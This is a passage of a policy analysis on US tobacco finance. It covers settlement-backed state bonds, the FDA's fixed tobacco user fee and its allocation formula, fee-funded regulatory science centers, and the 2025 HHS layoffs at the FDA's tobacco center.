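Steven Schroeder, who chaired the foundation, told Twombly that issuing bonds also gave states "a financial incentive to keep the tobacco industry healthy", because they would have to pay the bondholders if the companies stopped paying. This was a fair worry about states that had backed their bonds with tax revenue, as some were doing, but not about Washington, which owed the bondholders nothing from its taxes. Washington had passed part of the risk of falling sales to investors by selling them some of its settlement payments.

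The payments gave even the states that did not borrow an interest in the companies' survival. This became obvious in 2003, when an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay about $10 billion to smokers of "light" cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond, a guarantee that it could pay if it lost. It warned that this might prevent it from making its next settlement payment. Attorneys general from many states, whose offices had sued the company a few years earlier, asked the court to accept a smaller bond, and the judge cut it by almost half.

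States would have had little reason to intervene in a lawsuit between Philip Morris and its customers if the company had not been paying them. The attorneys general could reply that they were protecting money the company already owed their states and took no position on whether it should win the appeal. And if Philip Morris had gone bankrupt, people would have kept smoking other companies' cigarettes. The same financial interest motivated the escrow laws, although those laws also made cheap cigarettes more expensive.

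The settlement gives each state little financial reason to protect smoking among its own residents, because the annual payments are adjusted for national sales. Washington receives about 2% of those payments, so if it persuades its smokers to buy fewer cigarettes, the other states bear about 98% of the resulting loss. All the states do, however, have a reason to protect the companies.

Cigarette taxes give a state a stronger interest in local cigarette sales than the settlements do, because the state loses all of its own tax on every pack its residents stop buying. These taxes also bring in about twice as much as the settlements. Yet by November 2003, 32 states had raised their cigarette taxes in less than three years, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which seems inconsistent with wanting to protect cigarette sales.

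A tax increase can reduce smoking and raise revenue at the same time. The forecast for Washington's bonds assumed that a 10% increase in price would cut consumption by about 3%. Suppose smokers in a hypothetical state buy a million packs at $5 each, including $1 in state tax. If the state raises the tax by 50 cents and the price rises by the same amount, smokers will buy about 969,000 packs, but the state's revenue will rise from $1 million to about $1.45 million.

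Prevention programs cost money, and if they work they also reduce tax revenue, while any savings on medical care come mostly in later years. A legislature that cared only about its next budget would raise cigarette taxes and neglect prevention.

Many states both spent their settlement money and borrowed against it in the early 2000s. Indiana raised its cigarette tax in 2025 and sales fell, but in November 2026 advocates were still asking the state for more money to help people quit (Horton, *Indiana cigarette use down, advocates want more money for cessation programs*, 2026). One would expect this pattern from states that depend on tobacco revenue, but it does not prove that they cut prevention to protect that revenue. The 2001 recession had left large gaps in state budgets, and legislatures might have made the same cuts even without cigarette revenue.

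## How the FDA's tobacco user fee is set and divided

The states could spend their settlement money on anything, and their payments shrank as smoking declined. Congress avoided both problems in 2009 when it created the FDA's tobacco user fee in section 919 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA can spend the fee only on regulating tobacco, and the companies together owe the same total no matter how many cigarettes they sell.

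### The yearly total

Congress wrote the amounts into the law itself. The U.S. Code's *User fees* (2023) gives the full schedule:

| Fiscal year | Total fee, in millions |
|---|---|
| 2009 | $85 |
| 2010 | $235 |
| 2011 | $450 |
| 2012 | $477 |
| 2013 | $505 |
| 2014 | $534 |
| 2015 | $566 |
| 2016 | $599 |
| 2017 | $635 |
| 2018 | $672 |
| 2019 and every later year | $712 |

The law took effect in late June 2009 and the federal fiscal year ends in September, so companies owed only a little over a quarter of the first year's amount. The total fee rose by about 6% a year from 2011 to 2019 and has not changed since.

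The FDA may pay for tobacco regulation only with the user fees it collects from tobacco companies, and it may spend only the amounts that Congress approves in its annual spending laws.

### From the total to one company's bill

Congress borrowed the formula for dividing the fee from the Fair and Equitable Tobacco Reform Act of 2004, according to an FDA rule reproduced by vLex, a legal database. The 2004 law charged tobacco companies to fund payments to farmers who were losing their federal growing quotas. It sorted tobacco into six classes, which the 2009 law also uses.

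The FDA's regulation, in the eCFR's *User Fees*, sets out the calculation:

1. For each class, the FDA takes the quantity that companies shipped and owed tax on in the latest full calendar year. It multiplies this by the highest federal tax rate that applied to the class in 2003, which for ordinary cigarettes was 39 cents a pack.
2. It adds up the results for all six classes. Each class's share of the sum is its share of that year's fee.
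3. Each quarter, it divides a quarter of the class's fee among companies according to how much federal excise tax each paid on that class in the previous quarter. For cigars it uses the previous fiscal year.

The old tax rates serve only as weights, so that the FDA can compare packs of cigarettes with pounds of snuff. The FDA's *Tobacco User Fee Assessment Formulation by Product Class* gives these results for fiscal 2026:

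| Class | Share of the fee | Amount per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 83.9380% | $149,409,640 |
| Cigars | 13.5849% | $24,181,122 |
| Snuff | 1.4188% | $2,525,464 |
| Pipe tobacco | 0.9557% | $1,701,146 |
| Chewing tobacco | 0.0647% | $115,166 |
| Roll-your-own tobacco | 0.0375% | $66,750 |

Philip Morris USA, which makes Marlboro, had 45.2% of US retail cigarette sales in 2025, according to Altria's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). If it also paid 45.2% of the excise tax on cigarettes, its bill would work out as follows:

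- A quarter of $712 million is $178 million.
- Cigarette makers owe 83.938% of that, or $149.4 million.
- Philip Morris USA owes 45.2% of the cigarette makers' part, or $67.5 million.

That comes to about $270 million a year. The actual bill is probably somewhat lower, because the retail estimate leaves out some sales. The FDA's figures imply that companies shipped about 165 billion taxable cigarettes in 2024. Philip Morris USA shipped 68.6 billion of them, or 42%, which would make its quarterly bill about $62 million.

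Both figures are small compared with the settlement payments. Altria paid about $3.5 billion in 2025 for its state settlements and FDA fees combined, so the FDA fees were at most about 8% of that total.

Because the total is fixed, the fee per pack rises as sales fall. The FDA's table for fiscal 2016 and its latest one imply that taxable cigarette shipments fell 37% between 2014 and 2024. Over the same period, the fee rose from about 4.5 cents a pack to about 7 cents. Cigarette makers can easily pass this increase on to smokers. Philip Morris USA raised the list price of most Marlboros by 71 cents a pack in 2025.

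The FDA sends each company its bill at least 30 days before the end of the quarter, and payment is due by the quarter's last day. A company has 45 days to dispute the amount but normally has to pay it in the meantime. If it doesn't pay, the law treats its products as adulterated, which makes them illegal to sell. These rules favor the regulator much more than the settlement's favored the states, which spent about a decade arguing with the companies over the adjustment for 2003. But no company has to pay more than its own share, so the FDA can't make the others cover an unpaid bill.

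### How drug companies' fees differ

Drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since the early 1990s, but on different terms from tobacco companies. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority to assess and use drug fees*, a company owes a fee when it applies for approval of a drug. The fees expire unless Congress renews them every five years. The current authorization runs through fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026).

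Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over the size of the fees and how quickly it will review applications. In practice, the review goals they agree on have replaced the deadline in the law. The president's budget for fiscal 2027 proposes repealing the 180-day legal deadline for drug reviews so that the law matches the procedures long used under the fee programs, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *FDA-Related Legislative and Regulatory Proposals and Funding Change the President's FY27 Budget* (2026).

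The tobacco fee gives companies much less to bargain with than drug user fees do. It never expires, so companies can't demand concessions in return for supporting its renewal. A company's bill depends on what it sells, not on how many applications it files, and the FDA collects the same total whether it approves products or rejects them. This design suits an industry whose main product the regulator wants people to stop using. Unlike drug companies, which pay for faster decisions, tobacco companies pay mostly for supervision they would rather avoid.

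The disadvantage is that nobody has negotiated deadlines that the FDA must meet in return for the money. According to Altria, the Tobacco Control Act requires the FDA to decide on a new tobacco product application within 180 days. But GAO's *Tobacco Products*, published in September 2026, found that the FDA took an average of 507 days to finish reviewing tobacco applications of all kinds from 2018 to 2025. The agency missed its own goals for the first phase of review and did not collect the data to tell whether it was meeting its goals for the last phase.

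Some of this delay would have occurred even with better incentives. The FDA received more than 25 million applications in 2020 and 2021, up from about a thousand in the previous two years, because makers of e-cigarettes and other products already on sale had to apply to keep selling them. It had resolved all but about 132,000 by the end of 2025.

Congress also gets a regular chance to update the drug fees when it renews them every five years. It doesn't have to revisit the tobacco fee, and both the total and the list of companies that pay it are outdated.

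### What inflation has taken

US consumer prices rose by about 26% between 2019 and 2025, so $712 million in 2025 bought only what about $565 million had bought in 2019. Total fees would have had to rise to nearly $900 million to keep up with inflation, and the FDA can't use general tax revenue to fill the gap.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA's total fee money rose by 32% between fiscal 2021 and fiscal 2026, from $2.77 billion to $3.64 billion, while fee money for its tobacco program rose by less than 1%, from $682 million to $688 million. Most of the agency's growth came from drug and medical device fees, which Congress adjusts for inflation.

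The fixed total does not always limit what the FDA does. In fiscal 2025, department-wide cuts left the agency with unspent fee money. But the loss grows every year, and the FDA cannot recover it without a new law.

### Products that pay nothing

E-cigarettes were not yet on the US market when Congress listed the six classes in 2004. In 2016 the FDA extended its authority to all tobacco products, including e-cigarettes and cigars, but it could start charging fees only on those already on the list. A companion rule in the Federal Register (2016) required makers and importers of cigars and pipe tobacco to begin reporting the data needed to bill them that August.

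Until then, cigar and pipe tobacco companies did not pay the fee, and the law moved their share to the other classes. In fiscal 2016, this raised cigarette makers' share from the 87.1% they would otherwise have owed to 98.6%.

E-cigarette makers still pay no user fee, although *Tobacco Regulation Activities*, the FDA's report to Congress for fiscal 2025, describes work on e-cigarettes as "a sizable portion" of the Center for Tobacco Products' workload. Adding e-cigarettes to the list of products subject to the fee would not be enough to charge their makers, because the formula divides the fee according to federal excise tax, and there is no such tax on e-cigarettes.

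Nicotine pouches, which people hold under the lip, are also exempt from the fee, although makers of the snuff and chewing tobacco they are replacing have to pay it. Pouches made up 53.3% of the US oral tobacco market in 2025, up ten percentage points in a year, according to Altria.

Cigarette makers are therefore paying for the review of products that compete with theirs. This is less unfair to Altria, the largest of them, because it also owns the e-cigarette maker NJOY and the pouch brand on!, and neither adds to its user fee.

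### The premium cigar ruling

The list of payers can also shrink. In August 2023 a federal court canceled the 2016 extension of the FDA's authority to premium cigars, so their makers no longer owed the fee on them. An appeals court largely agreed in January 2025 but asked the lower court to reconsider its definition of these cigars. In April 2026 the lower court kept its eight-part definition, which requires, among other things, that a premium cigar be handmade, have a whole-leaf wrapper and have no filter.

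The ruling helped reduce the FDA's collections for fiscal 2025 to $698.8 million. The agency had usually collected 99.8% of the $712 million, so it received about $12 million less than normal.

The ruling also caused a practical problem, because companies report the tax they pay on all their cigars together. The FDA (2026) told cigar makers in a letter that it couldn't determine how much of each company's tax came from premium cigars, so it would keep billing them for all their cigars. A company can now withhold the part of the fee it attributes to premium cigars if it files a dispute with documents supporting the amount. The FDA does not intend to refund fees for quarters before the 2023 ruling.

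The FDA wanted to collect the missing money from other companies but was still considering how. The law lets it reassign the fees of a whole class that it doesn't regulate, but premium cigars are only part of a class. Those companies might sue if the FDA raised their fees.

### Attempts to change the fee

Senator Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire introduced a bill in March 2026 that would deal with both inflation and the missing payers. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Resources To Prevent Youth Vaping Act* would make three main changes:

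- The total would rise to $826.2 million for fiscal 2027, an increase of 16%.
- From fiscal 2028 it would rise with consumer prices.
- From fiscal 2029 the makers of every kind of tobacco product that the FDA regulates would pay.

The increase would restore only part of the purchasing power lost to inflation. Indexing the total from 2028 would prevent further losses but make the existing loss permanent.

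The bill would divide the new payers' part of the fee among them by sales in dollars instead of excise tax. It appears to leave the size of that part to a formula that the FDA would write. If the FDA missed the 2029 deadline for the formula, the existing six classes would continue to pay the whole fee.

Cigarette makers would pay more at first but might later pay less. At this year's percentages, Philip Morris USA's estimated quarterly bill would rise from $67.5 million to about $78 million in fiscal 2027. If makers of the new products came to pay more than about 14% of the total, the companies that already pay the fee would owe less than they do now, before adjusting for inflation.

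The bill has little chance of passing this year. The *Resources to Prevent Youth Vaping Act* page on congress.wiki lists no progress after the day Shaheen introduced the bill, which will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The administration has not proposed a similar change, and its budget for fiscal 2027 assumes the usual $712 million. The tobacco proposals that Faegre Drinker lists are stricter import requirements, inspections based on risk instead of every two years, narrower court review of the FDA's decisions, and authority over nicotine analogs (chemicals designed to imitate nicotine). Authority over analogs would give the FDA another type of product to regulate without requiring its makers to pay the fee.

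The industry's clearest objection to the fee has come from cigar companies, which went to court to escape FDA regulation altogether. Altria's public complaints are more about how the FDA uses its authority. It wants faster decisions on its new products and more action against illegal e-cigarettes. On its fourth-quarter 2025 earnings call, Altria welcomed a new law that reserves at least $200 million of the fees for enforcement, according to AllMind AI's *Altria Group Q4 2025 Altria Group Inc Earnings Call*. The FDA spent about $144 million on compliance and enforcement in fiscal 2025. Because the fee total is fixed, the extra money must come from other tobacco work once the FDA has used up its savings.

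Opponents of new spending on vaping can also point out that fewer teenagers now vape. Bentley (2026), in *Youth vaping has collapsed, but lawmakers want $500 million to fight it*, makes this argument for the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, about a different bill. It is a fair argument against funding more youth campaigns but a weaker one against charging e-cigarette makers, because the FDA has to review their applications and act against illegal products however many teenagers vape.

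But a fee on e-cigarettes would be hard to collect. Altria estimated that more than 20 million Americans vaped at the end of 2025 and nearly 15 million of them used disposable devices. It believes most flavored disposables have evaded FDA regulation. Companies that sell illegally are unlikely to send the FDA monthly sales figures, so legal sellers would pay nearly all of the new fee. That would give illegal sellers a further price advantage, much as the settlement helped cigarette companies that had not signed it.

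## How the Tobacco Centers of Regulatory Science choose and fund research

The FDA spends part of the tobacco fee on research at universities. Its main program for this is the Tobacco Centers of Regulatory Science ("the centers"), teams of researchers who study questions relevant to how the agency regulates tobacco. The FDA has a large say in what the centers study, while the tobacco companies that pay for them through the fee have none.

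### From the fee to a grant

The FDA's Center for Tobacco Products supplies the money and the priority topics. NIH invites proposals, arranges peer review and administers the awards, and universities do the research. Several NIH institutes share the administrative work. For example, the National Cancer Institute (NCI) managed four of the nine centers chosen in 2018, according to NCI's *Tobacco Regulatory Science*.

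The rules for the 2018 round are in NIH's *Tobacco Centers of Regulatory Science for Research Relevant to the Family Smoking* (2017). At each step, someone could turn down a proposal or part of one:

| Step | What happens | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing topics | The agencies list what they will and won't fund | The FDA, with NIH |
| Screening | Staff check that each proposal is on topic and within the FDA's legal authority | The FDA and NIH |
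| Peer review | Scientists score the proposals that pass | The review panel |
| Second review | An NIH advisory council considers the proposals the panel recommended | The council |
| Funding | Officials weigh scientific merit, available money and the program's priorities | NIH and the FDA |
| Research | Centers ask permission to change a project's aims or start a pilot study | The FDA and NIH |

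The agencies screen proposals before peer review, so the reviewers never see one that the agencies consider off topic, however good the science. The 2017 rules excluded seven topics that the FDA might legally have been able to fund, including picture warnings on cigarette packs, short-term studies of low-nicotine cigarettes and most basic research on how diseases develop. The reviewers also had to consider how clearly applicants explained what their findings could contribute to the FDA's decisions.

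At the Council for Tobacco Research, too, independent scientists judged projects after the funder had chosen the field. But the tobacco companies that funded the Council gained from research that avoided the question of smoking's harms, whereas the FDA needs evidence that will hold up when companies challenge its rules. The FDA and NIH also publish what they have decided not to fund.

### Control after the award

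In 2013 the agencies used ordinary center grants (P50s), according to NIH. Since 2018 they have used cooperative agreements, which give federal staff a formal part in the work. Under the 2017 rules, starting in its second year, each center had to set aside $200,000 a year for rapid-response projects on urgent questions, and both agencies had to approve those projects. NIH could recommend suspending or ending an award if a center made too little progress or ignored the program's policies.

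A steering committee set those policies. Each center had one vote, as did the FDA. If all four participating NIH institutes sent a representative, the centers held nine of the 16 votes. The FDA could not outvote them, though NIH controlled the money.

The researchers kept a good deal of freedom over the science. They defined their objectives, analyzed and owned their data, and were responsible for publishing the results. The terms did not give the FDA power to approve or block papers. The University of Michigan's center asks its researchers to include a standard disclaimer, reproduced in CAsToR's *TCORS*, stating that the content is solely the authors' responsibility and does not necessarily represent the views of NIH or the FDA.

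NIH's rules on tobacco money are looser than the American Legacy Foundation's ban. NIH only referred applicants to guidance on how such money could affect the credibility of the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), one of the institutes that fund tobacco research.

### Three rounds, with less money

The FDA and NIH have chosen centers three times, in 2013, 2018 and 2023. FDA's *Tobacco Centers of Regulatory Science (TCORS)* gives the 2023 total, and an archived FDA page gives the 2018 total. The 2013 total comes from *Impact of Missing Science on FDA-CTP Decisions*, a critical article from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

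| Round | Centers | Five-year total, in millions | Average per year, in millions | Share of the tobacco fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 14 | $273 | $54.6 | 9.6% |
| 2018 | 9 | $151 | $30.2 | 4.3% |
| 2023 | 7 | $140 | $28.0 | 3.9% |

The shares are calculated by assuming that each round drew on five years of fees, starting with the year of the awards. The average center received $19.5 million in the 2013 round and $20 million in the 2023 round, so the agencies saved money by funding fewer centers rather than smaller ones. They did this even though the fee rose by 41% between 2013 and 2019 and could easily have covered a program of the original size.

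The seven current centers are at Ohio State, Penn State, Yale and the universities of Kentucky, Michigan, North Carolina and Southern California. Their grants cover fiscal 2023 to 2027.

### What a center contains

Each center runs at least three research projects on a common theme, supported by shared services called "cores". An administrative core manages the center, and in the 2018 round every center also needed a core for training students and new researchers. Other cores are optional. At Ohio State, one core tracks which products are on sale and how companies market them, and another analyzes the chemistry and toxicity of products with different kinds and amounts of nicotine, according to AI Analytics' *The Ohio State University Tobacco Center of Regulatory Science (OSU-TCORS)*, a copy of the NIH grant record.

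A center's theme can be fairly broad. In 2018 the University of Pennsylvania and Rutgers received $18 million to study how marketing, labeling and packaging affect tobacco users and non-users, according to Rutgers' *Tobacco Center of Regulatory Science (TCORS)*. The Michigan center builds models to estimate how an FDA rule would change smoking and health.

A coordinating center connects the other centers, helps them share findings and organizes training. Westat, a research company, and the University of Illinois at Chicago lead it jointly. When NIH renewed the coordinating center's funding, it added a yearly fund for urgent questions from the FDA, open to researchers outside the government.

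### The PATH study and other fee-funded research

The fee also pays for research outside the centers. The largest project is probably the Population Assessment of Tobacco and Health (PATH) study, which has followed a nationally representative sample of Americans since 2013. NIDA runs it with the FDA, and Westat collects the data. Because the study returns to the same people for repeated interviews, researchers can see who starts vaping, who switches from cigarettes and who goes back to smoking. Some participants also give blood or urine samples, which show what they have been exposed to.

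NIDA's *PATH Study Timeline* (2026) lists 32,320 adults and 13,651 people aged 12 to 17 in the first wave of interviews. The 2024 wave had 31,477 adults and 8,002 young people, after the study had twice recruited new participants. The ninth main wave began in February 2026 and was due to finish in December.

The current PATH contract runs until January 2029, and FDA promised at least four more main waves in *CTP and NIDA Announce the Continuation of the Population Assessment of Tobacco* (2024). ExecutiveBiz's *Westat Secures $809M PATH Study Data Collection Support Contract* values one PATH contract, probably this one, at up to $809.1 million. That maximum is well above the $564 million that all three rounds of centers received together.

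The study serves far more researchers than the centers do, because outside scientists can download much of the data and apply for the rest. By the end of 2025 it had led to 1,236 publications, including some that only used its methods or cited its questions. The FDA and NIDA were still training new users in 2026, through free online workshops in August and September (FDA, *PATH Study Data User Workshop*, 2026).

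The fee also pays for smaller projects. In *NIH Updates*, a March 2026 presentation to researchers, Freedman (2026) and other NIH officials described a center for rapid surveillance at Rutgers and Westat and another at Johns Hopkins that studies how to tell people about the relative risks of tobacco products. The FDA and NIH also plan to spend $7 million on about eight larger individual projects in fiscal 2027, according to a forecast by NIH (2025).

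### From a question about nicotine to a proposed rule

The centers' work on low-nicotine cigarettes shows how a research question can lead toward a regulation. The FDA can set standards for tobacco products, so it could order companies to remove most of the nicotine from cigarettes. Before doing so, it needed to know how smokers would react, including whether they would smoke more to make up for the missing nicotine and whether the change would be especially hard on people with mental illness.

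Researchers could not buy suitable cigarettes in shops. In October 2012, while inviting proposals for the first centers, NIH announced that NIDA could supply cigarettes made for research.

The University of Vermont's center tested low-nicotine cigarettes on smokers who might find the change hardest. *Changes in Cigarette Consumption With Reduced Nicotine Content Cigarettes Among Smokers* (Higgins, Tidey and colleagues, 2020) reported three randomized trials among people with psychiatric conditions or socioeconomic disadvantage. The team then ran three more trials, with 326 participants, to test whether e-cigarettes would help. People given low-nicotine cigarettes smoked fewer a day, and the drop was significantly larger if they could also use e-cigarettes in flavors they liked. *Reduced Nicotine Cigarettes and E-Cigarettes in High-Risk Populations* (Higgins, Sigmon and colleagues, 2024) concluded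 that flavored e-cigarettes could strengthen a nicotine-reduction policy.

This work closely matched what the FDA wanted. The 2017 rules excluded short-term studies of low-nicotine cigarettes but gave priority to research on how people use these cigarettes alongside other tobacco products.

Penn State's center studied gradually reducing the nicotine in cigarettes. Its trial, *The effects of reduced nicotine content cigarettes on biomarkers of nicotine*, enrolled 188 smokers who had a current or past mood or anxiety disorder and did not plan to quit soon. Half switched in five steps over 18 weeks from cigarettes with 11.6 milligrams of nicotine to ones with 0.2 milligrams. About three-quarters of all participants completed this part of the trial. According to the protocol for another Penn State trial, *Reduced nicotine content cigarettes in smokers of low socioeconomic status*, the FDA uses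 such data to evaluate lower nicotine levels.

In January 2025 the FDA (2025) proposed limiting nicotine in cigarettes to 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco (R Street Institute, *The Center for Tobacco Products*), which would cut the amount by 95% (Matthius, 2025, *Reducing Nicotine in Cigarettes*). Many groups had studied low-nicotine cigarettes, so neither center can take sole credit for the proposal. But the two centers had studied one of its main uncertainties, how it would affect vulnerable smokers.

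The proposal came more than eleven years after the first centers opened, and the FDA has not finalized it. Staff cuts in 2025 eliminated the team that drafted the agency's tobacco rules, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute.

### How much the FDA uses the research

According to NIH's *Tobacco Centers of Regulatory Science*, the centers have produced more than 1,800 publications, and the FDA has cited many of them in proposed rules. The centers have also trained new researchers. *Fostering Tobacco Regulatory Team Science through a multisite, virtual fellowship program* describes a fellowship that the American Heart Association's center started in 2014, with weekly online seminars and a yearly meeting for researchers at several universities.

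The best figures on how regulators use this research cover everything the FDA's tobacco center funds, not just the university centers. In conference slides, Cecil (2023), an official in the FDA's tobacco science office, counted the citations to peer-reviewed papers in two proposed rules, one to ban menthol cigarettes and one to ban flavored cigars. Of the 504 citations, 131 (26%) were to papers the FDA had funded.

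This shows that the research reached the people who wrote the rules. It is weaker evidence that the research was good, because the FDA chose both what to fund and what to cite. The research also did not get the menthol ban into force. Rutgers' *Tobacco Companies Flooded Federal Comment Process That Stalled Menthol Cigarette Ban* reports that the proposal stalled after a very large number of public comments, most of them form letters.

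Outsiders can count the citations in a proposed rule, but they have a harder time tracing the research into decisions about particular products, partly because they can't check analyses that the FDA doesn't publish. In 2024, Matthew Farrelly, who had led the evaluations of the foundation's "truth" campaign and was by then running the FDA's tobacco science office, said the agency also used many unpublished analyses of PATH data in its decisions.

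### Research limited to what the FDA can regulate

The program is narrow because the fee can pay only for tobacco regulation. The FDA can't set cigarette taxes, for example, so a study of how taxes affect smoking would probably not qualify. *A bibliometric analysis on tobacco regulation investigators*, by Li, Okamoto and colleagues (2015), found that funded researchers published on topics that matched the FDA's priorities well.

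Some priorities are very specific. NIH's *Tobacco Regulatory Science Small Grant Program for New Investigators*, which is separate from the centers, invited proposals on how much propylene glycol it takes to affect microbial growth in cigar and pipe tobacco. Funding such a specific question is closer to ordering a test than to supporting independent research.

The small-grant program also excluded studies of marketing, public communication and the effects of the FDA's own actions. The last exclusion is the most worrying, because a regulator should not be able to avoid evaluation by declining to pay for it. But the centers can study the effects of FDA rules, and the Michigan center exists mainly to do that.

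The centers' narrow focus does less harm because researchers with other questions can apply for ordinary NIH money. NCI's tobacco control branch, for example, had 109 active grants totaling $84.4 million in fiscal 2025, though the fee may also fund some of them. The branch's priorities include policy research and helping people quit.

### Slow results

Awards in the 2018 round came 14 months after the July 2017 application deadline, and the research then takes years. R Street complained that the FDA was in the last stages of banning menthol cigarettes when it funded a $3.9 million study of how a ban would affect smokers. The study was due to end in April 2028, and R Street thought the agency should wait for the results.

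That would have been a poor reason to delay the ban, since the FDA already had a large literature on menthol. *The actual and anticipated effects of a menthol cigarette ban* (Cadham, Sanchez-Romero et al., 2020) had reviewed evidence on such bans two years before the FDA proposed its own. A study that continues after a ban can also measure whether the ban worked. But the proposal stalled, so the study may well finish before any ban begins.

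The complaint about speed is fair in other cases. The FDA proposed its ban on flavored cigars in 2022. *The Public Health Impact of a Ban on Flavored Cigars* (Levy, Cadham and colleagues, 2024), written by a team that included two leaders of the Michigan center, appeared two years later. It used PATH interviews that had ended in January 2018, before disposable e-cigarettes became popular.

The rapid-response projects and the new surveillance center are meant to fix this. Tobacco Reporter, a trade magazine, said the surveillance center was meant to produce usable information before traditional surveys can. Rutgers School of Public Health's *Rutgers-Led Center Spots Emerging Tobacco Threats Years Faster Than Conventional Surveillance* claims success in its title, but Rutgers runs the center. Faster surveys can show that teenagers have taken up a new product, but not what it does to their lungs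 after ten years.

### Pressure to agree with the FDA

Researchers who depend on the FDA for money might avoid criticizing it. The agency screens their proposals, must approve changes to their projects and helps decide which centers to fund next. Participants in the centers' meetings may also have to sign agreements not to disclose unpublished information.

Some centers have openly lobbied the FDA. In August 2023, researchers from the center at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), sent the agency a comment whose title began *CTP should finalize the proposed rules prohibiting menthol in cigarettes* (Lempert, Ling and colleagues, 2023). It also asked for the rules to cover chemicals that imitate menthol. Another comment, on a list kept by UCSF, urged the FDA not to renew an order that lets a company market its snus, a moist tobacco pouch, as less harmful.

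UCSF was not among the seven centers announced the next month. This is not good evidence of retaliation, because the selection was probably almost finished by then and the comment supported rules the FDA had proposed.

But these comments are weak evidence against the charge of deference, because UCSF wanted the FDA to go further in the direction it was already going. The Vermont trials are better evidence of independence. By March 2023 the FDA had rejected applications for millions of products, mostly e-cigarettes, and it considered flavored ones a substantial and well-established risk to young people. The following year, researchers it had funded published evidence that flavored e-cigarettes could help adults smoke less. One example doesn't rule out subtler pressure, such as researchers not proposing projects they expect the FDA to dislike.

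### The dispute over harm reduction

Supporters of harm reduction want smokers who can't or won't give up nicotine to switch to less dangerous products, such as e-cigarettes. The R Street Institute argues that the FDA has spent years and hundreds of millions of dollars on research yet still cites gaps in the science as a reason not to authorize these products. In October 2026, its *The Public Health Cost of FDA's Tobacco Review Delays* added that avoidable delays cause deaths when they prolong smoking.

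Companies are responsible for providing much of the missing evidence. A university study of e-cigarettes in general can't show that a particular device has a safe battery or that its liquid is free of toxic contaminants. The FDA has also asked for evidence that flavored e-cigarettes help adult smokers more than tobacco-flavored ones do, by enough to outweigh the risk to young people. It expected this evidence to come from randomized trials or studies that follow people over time.

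R Street has a stronger case on questions that apply to every company, such as whether flavors help adults switch. One company has little reason to pay for an answer that its competitors can use, so a levy is a good way to fund this research. The FDA funded a $3.9 million study of flavors and switching, but the study began only in 2023 and is due to end in 2028. R Street's other complaint, that smoking deaths have barely changed since 2009, is weaker because most of those deaths result from decades of past smoking.

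The research agenda may be moving toward the critics' position. At the March 2026 presentation, NIDA listed switching, rather than complete abstinence, among its areas of opportunity. The Johns Hopkins center's work on relative risk could help smokers understand why switching might benefit them.

### The next round

In a February 2026 notice, NIH strongly encouraged applicants for fee-funded research grants to check with its staff before applying. The notice covers only the small grants for new researchers, not the centers. Applicants could send a one-page draft of their aims by May 14, two months before the final deadline, to find out whether their topic qualified. NIH would withdraw off-topic applications before peer review.

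The consultation saves people from writing proposals that nobody will review. It also lets officials steer researchers earlier and makes it harder for outsiders to see how many ideas were dropped at that stage. The effect so far is small, because the small-grant program planned at most four awards in fiscal 2026. It would matter more if NIH did the same for the centers. Applicants to the 2023 round had a joint briefing from NIH and FDA staff, but attendance was optional.

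The fourth round of centers has not opened. In July 2026, NIH's *Tobacco Centers of Regulatory Science (TCORS) (Clinical Trial Optional)* announced that the agencies intended to hold one. It estimated that applications would open on June 14, 2027, and close on November 10, with awards following on September 1, 2028. If NIH keeps to that schedule, the new centers will start about when the current grants run out.

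The forecast doesn't give a budget or the number of centers. It lists the awards as grants rather than cooperative agreements. If the final rules do the same, FDA staff could have a smaller formal role.

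## Political control over fee-funded tobacco research

The tobacco fee gives the FDA a guaranteed income but doesn't ensure that the money gets spent. The FDA is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose secretary answers to the president. In 2025, while the companies kept paying the fee, HHS tried to lay off about a fifth of the staff at the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products. That fall, the FDA was holding $374 million in fees that it had not committed to any use.

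Donald Trump's first administration had proposed a more drastic change in its fiscal 2021 budget, which would have taken tobacco regulation away from the FDA. Trump saw this as a way to return the agency to its traditional mission, according to Citeline's *Trump Budget Would Remove Tobacco From FDA, Increase Dependency On User Fees*. Congress left tobacco regulation with the FDA.

### The layoffs of 2025

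On March 27, 2025, HHS announced that it would lay off 10,000 people and merge its 28 divisions into 15. In all, it expected to shrink from 82,000 employees to 62,000 and save taxpayers $1.8 billion a year, according to CSP Daily News' *19 attorneys general sue Trump administration over dismantling HHS*. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. called the plan a "win-win for taxpayers and for those that HHS serves."

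That argument did not apply to the tobacco center. The companies' fees pay its staff, so layoffs there save taxpayers nothing, according to Truth Initiative's *What federal health agency cuts mean for tobacco control* (2026). Layoffs would not have saved the companies anything either, because their total bill is fixed.

HHS sent layoff notices to 229 of the center's employees between March 31 and May 2. It also removed the center's director, Brian King, and put two leaders of its science office on leave while it proposed to reassign them. Over the next ten months it took the notices back. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Notice of Factual Developments Relevant to Plaintiffs' Claims* (2026) includes a sworn statement in which an FDA official gives the dates:

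| Notices withdrawn | Employees | Some of the work they did |
|---|---|---|
| May 1, 2025 | 21 | Answering public records requests |
| May 5, 2025 | 50 | Managing state contracts for compliance checks, and fines |
| May 14, 2025 | 18 | Administering the user fee |
| June 6, 2025 | 24 | Regulations |
| September 12, 2025 | 10 | Running the youth advertising campaign |
| February 3, 2026 | 98 | Managing contracts and grants, handling complaints, helping small businesses |

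The remaining eight people took other jobs in the center. Both science leaders were back by early November 2025.

HHS does not seem to have looked closely at what these people did before sending the notices. For about six weeks, it planned to dismiss some of the people who administer the companies' fees. The regulations office had 24 employees in September 2025, so the notices probably covered all or nearly all of them.

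Kennedy had said it was more efficient to lay people off at once and correct mistakes later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kennedy's HHS Firings, 'Dismantling' Halted by Federal Court*. He estimated that HHS had sent 20% of its layoff notices in error. HHS eventually withdrew all the notices at the tobacco center except those of the eight people who had changed jobs. Its spokesman, Andrew Nixon, still defended the overall plan, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the department had become "wasteful, inefficient and resistant to change".

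### The states' lawsuit

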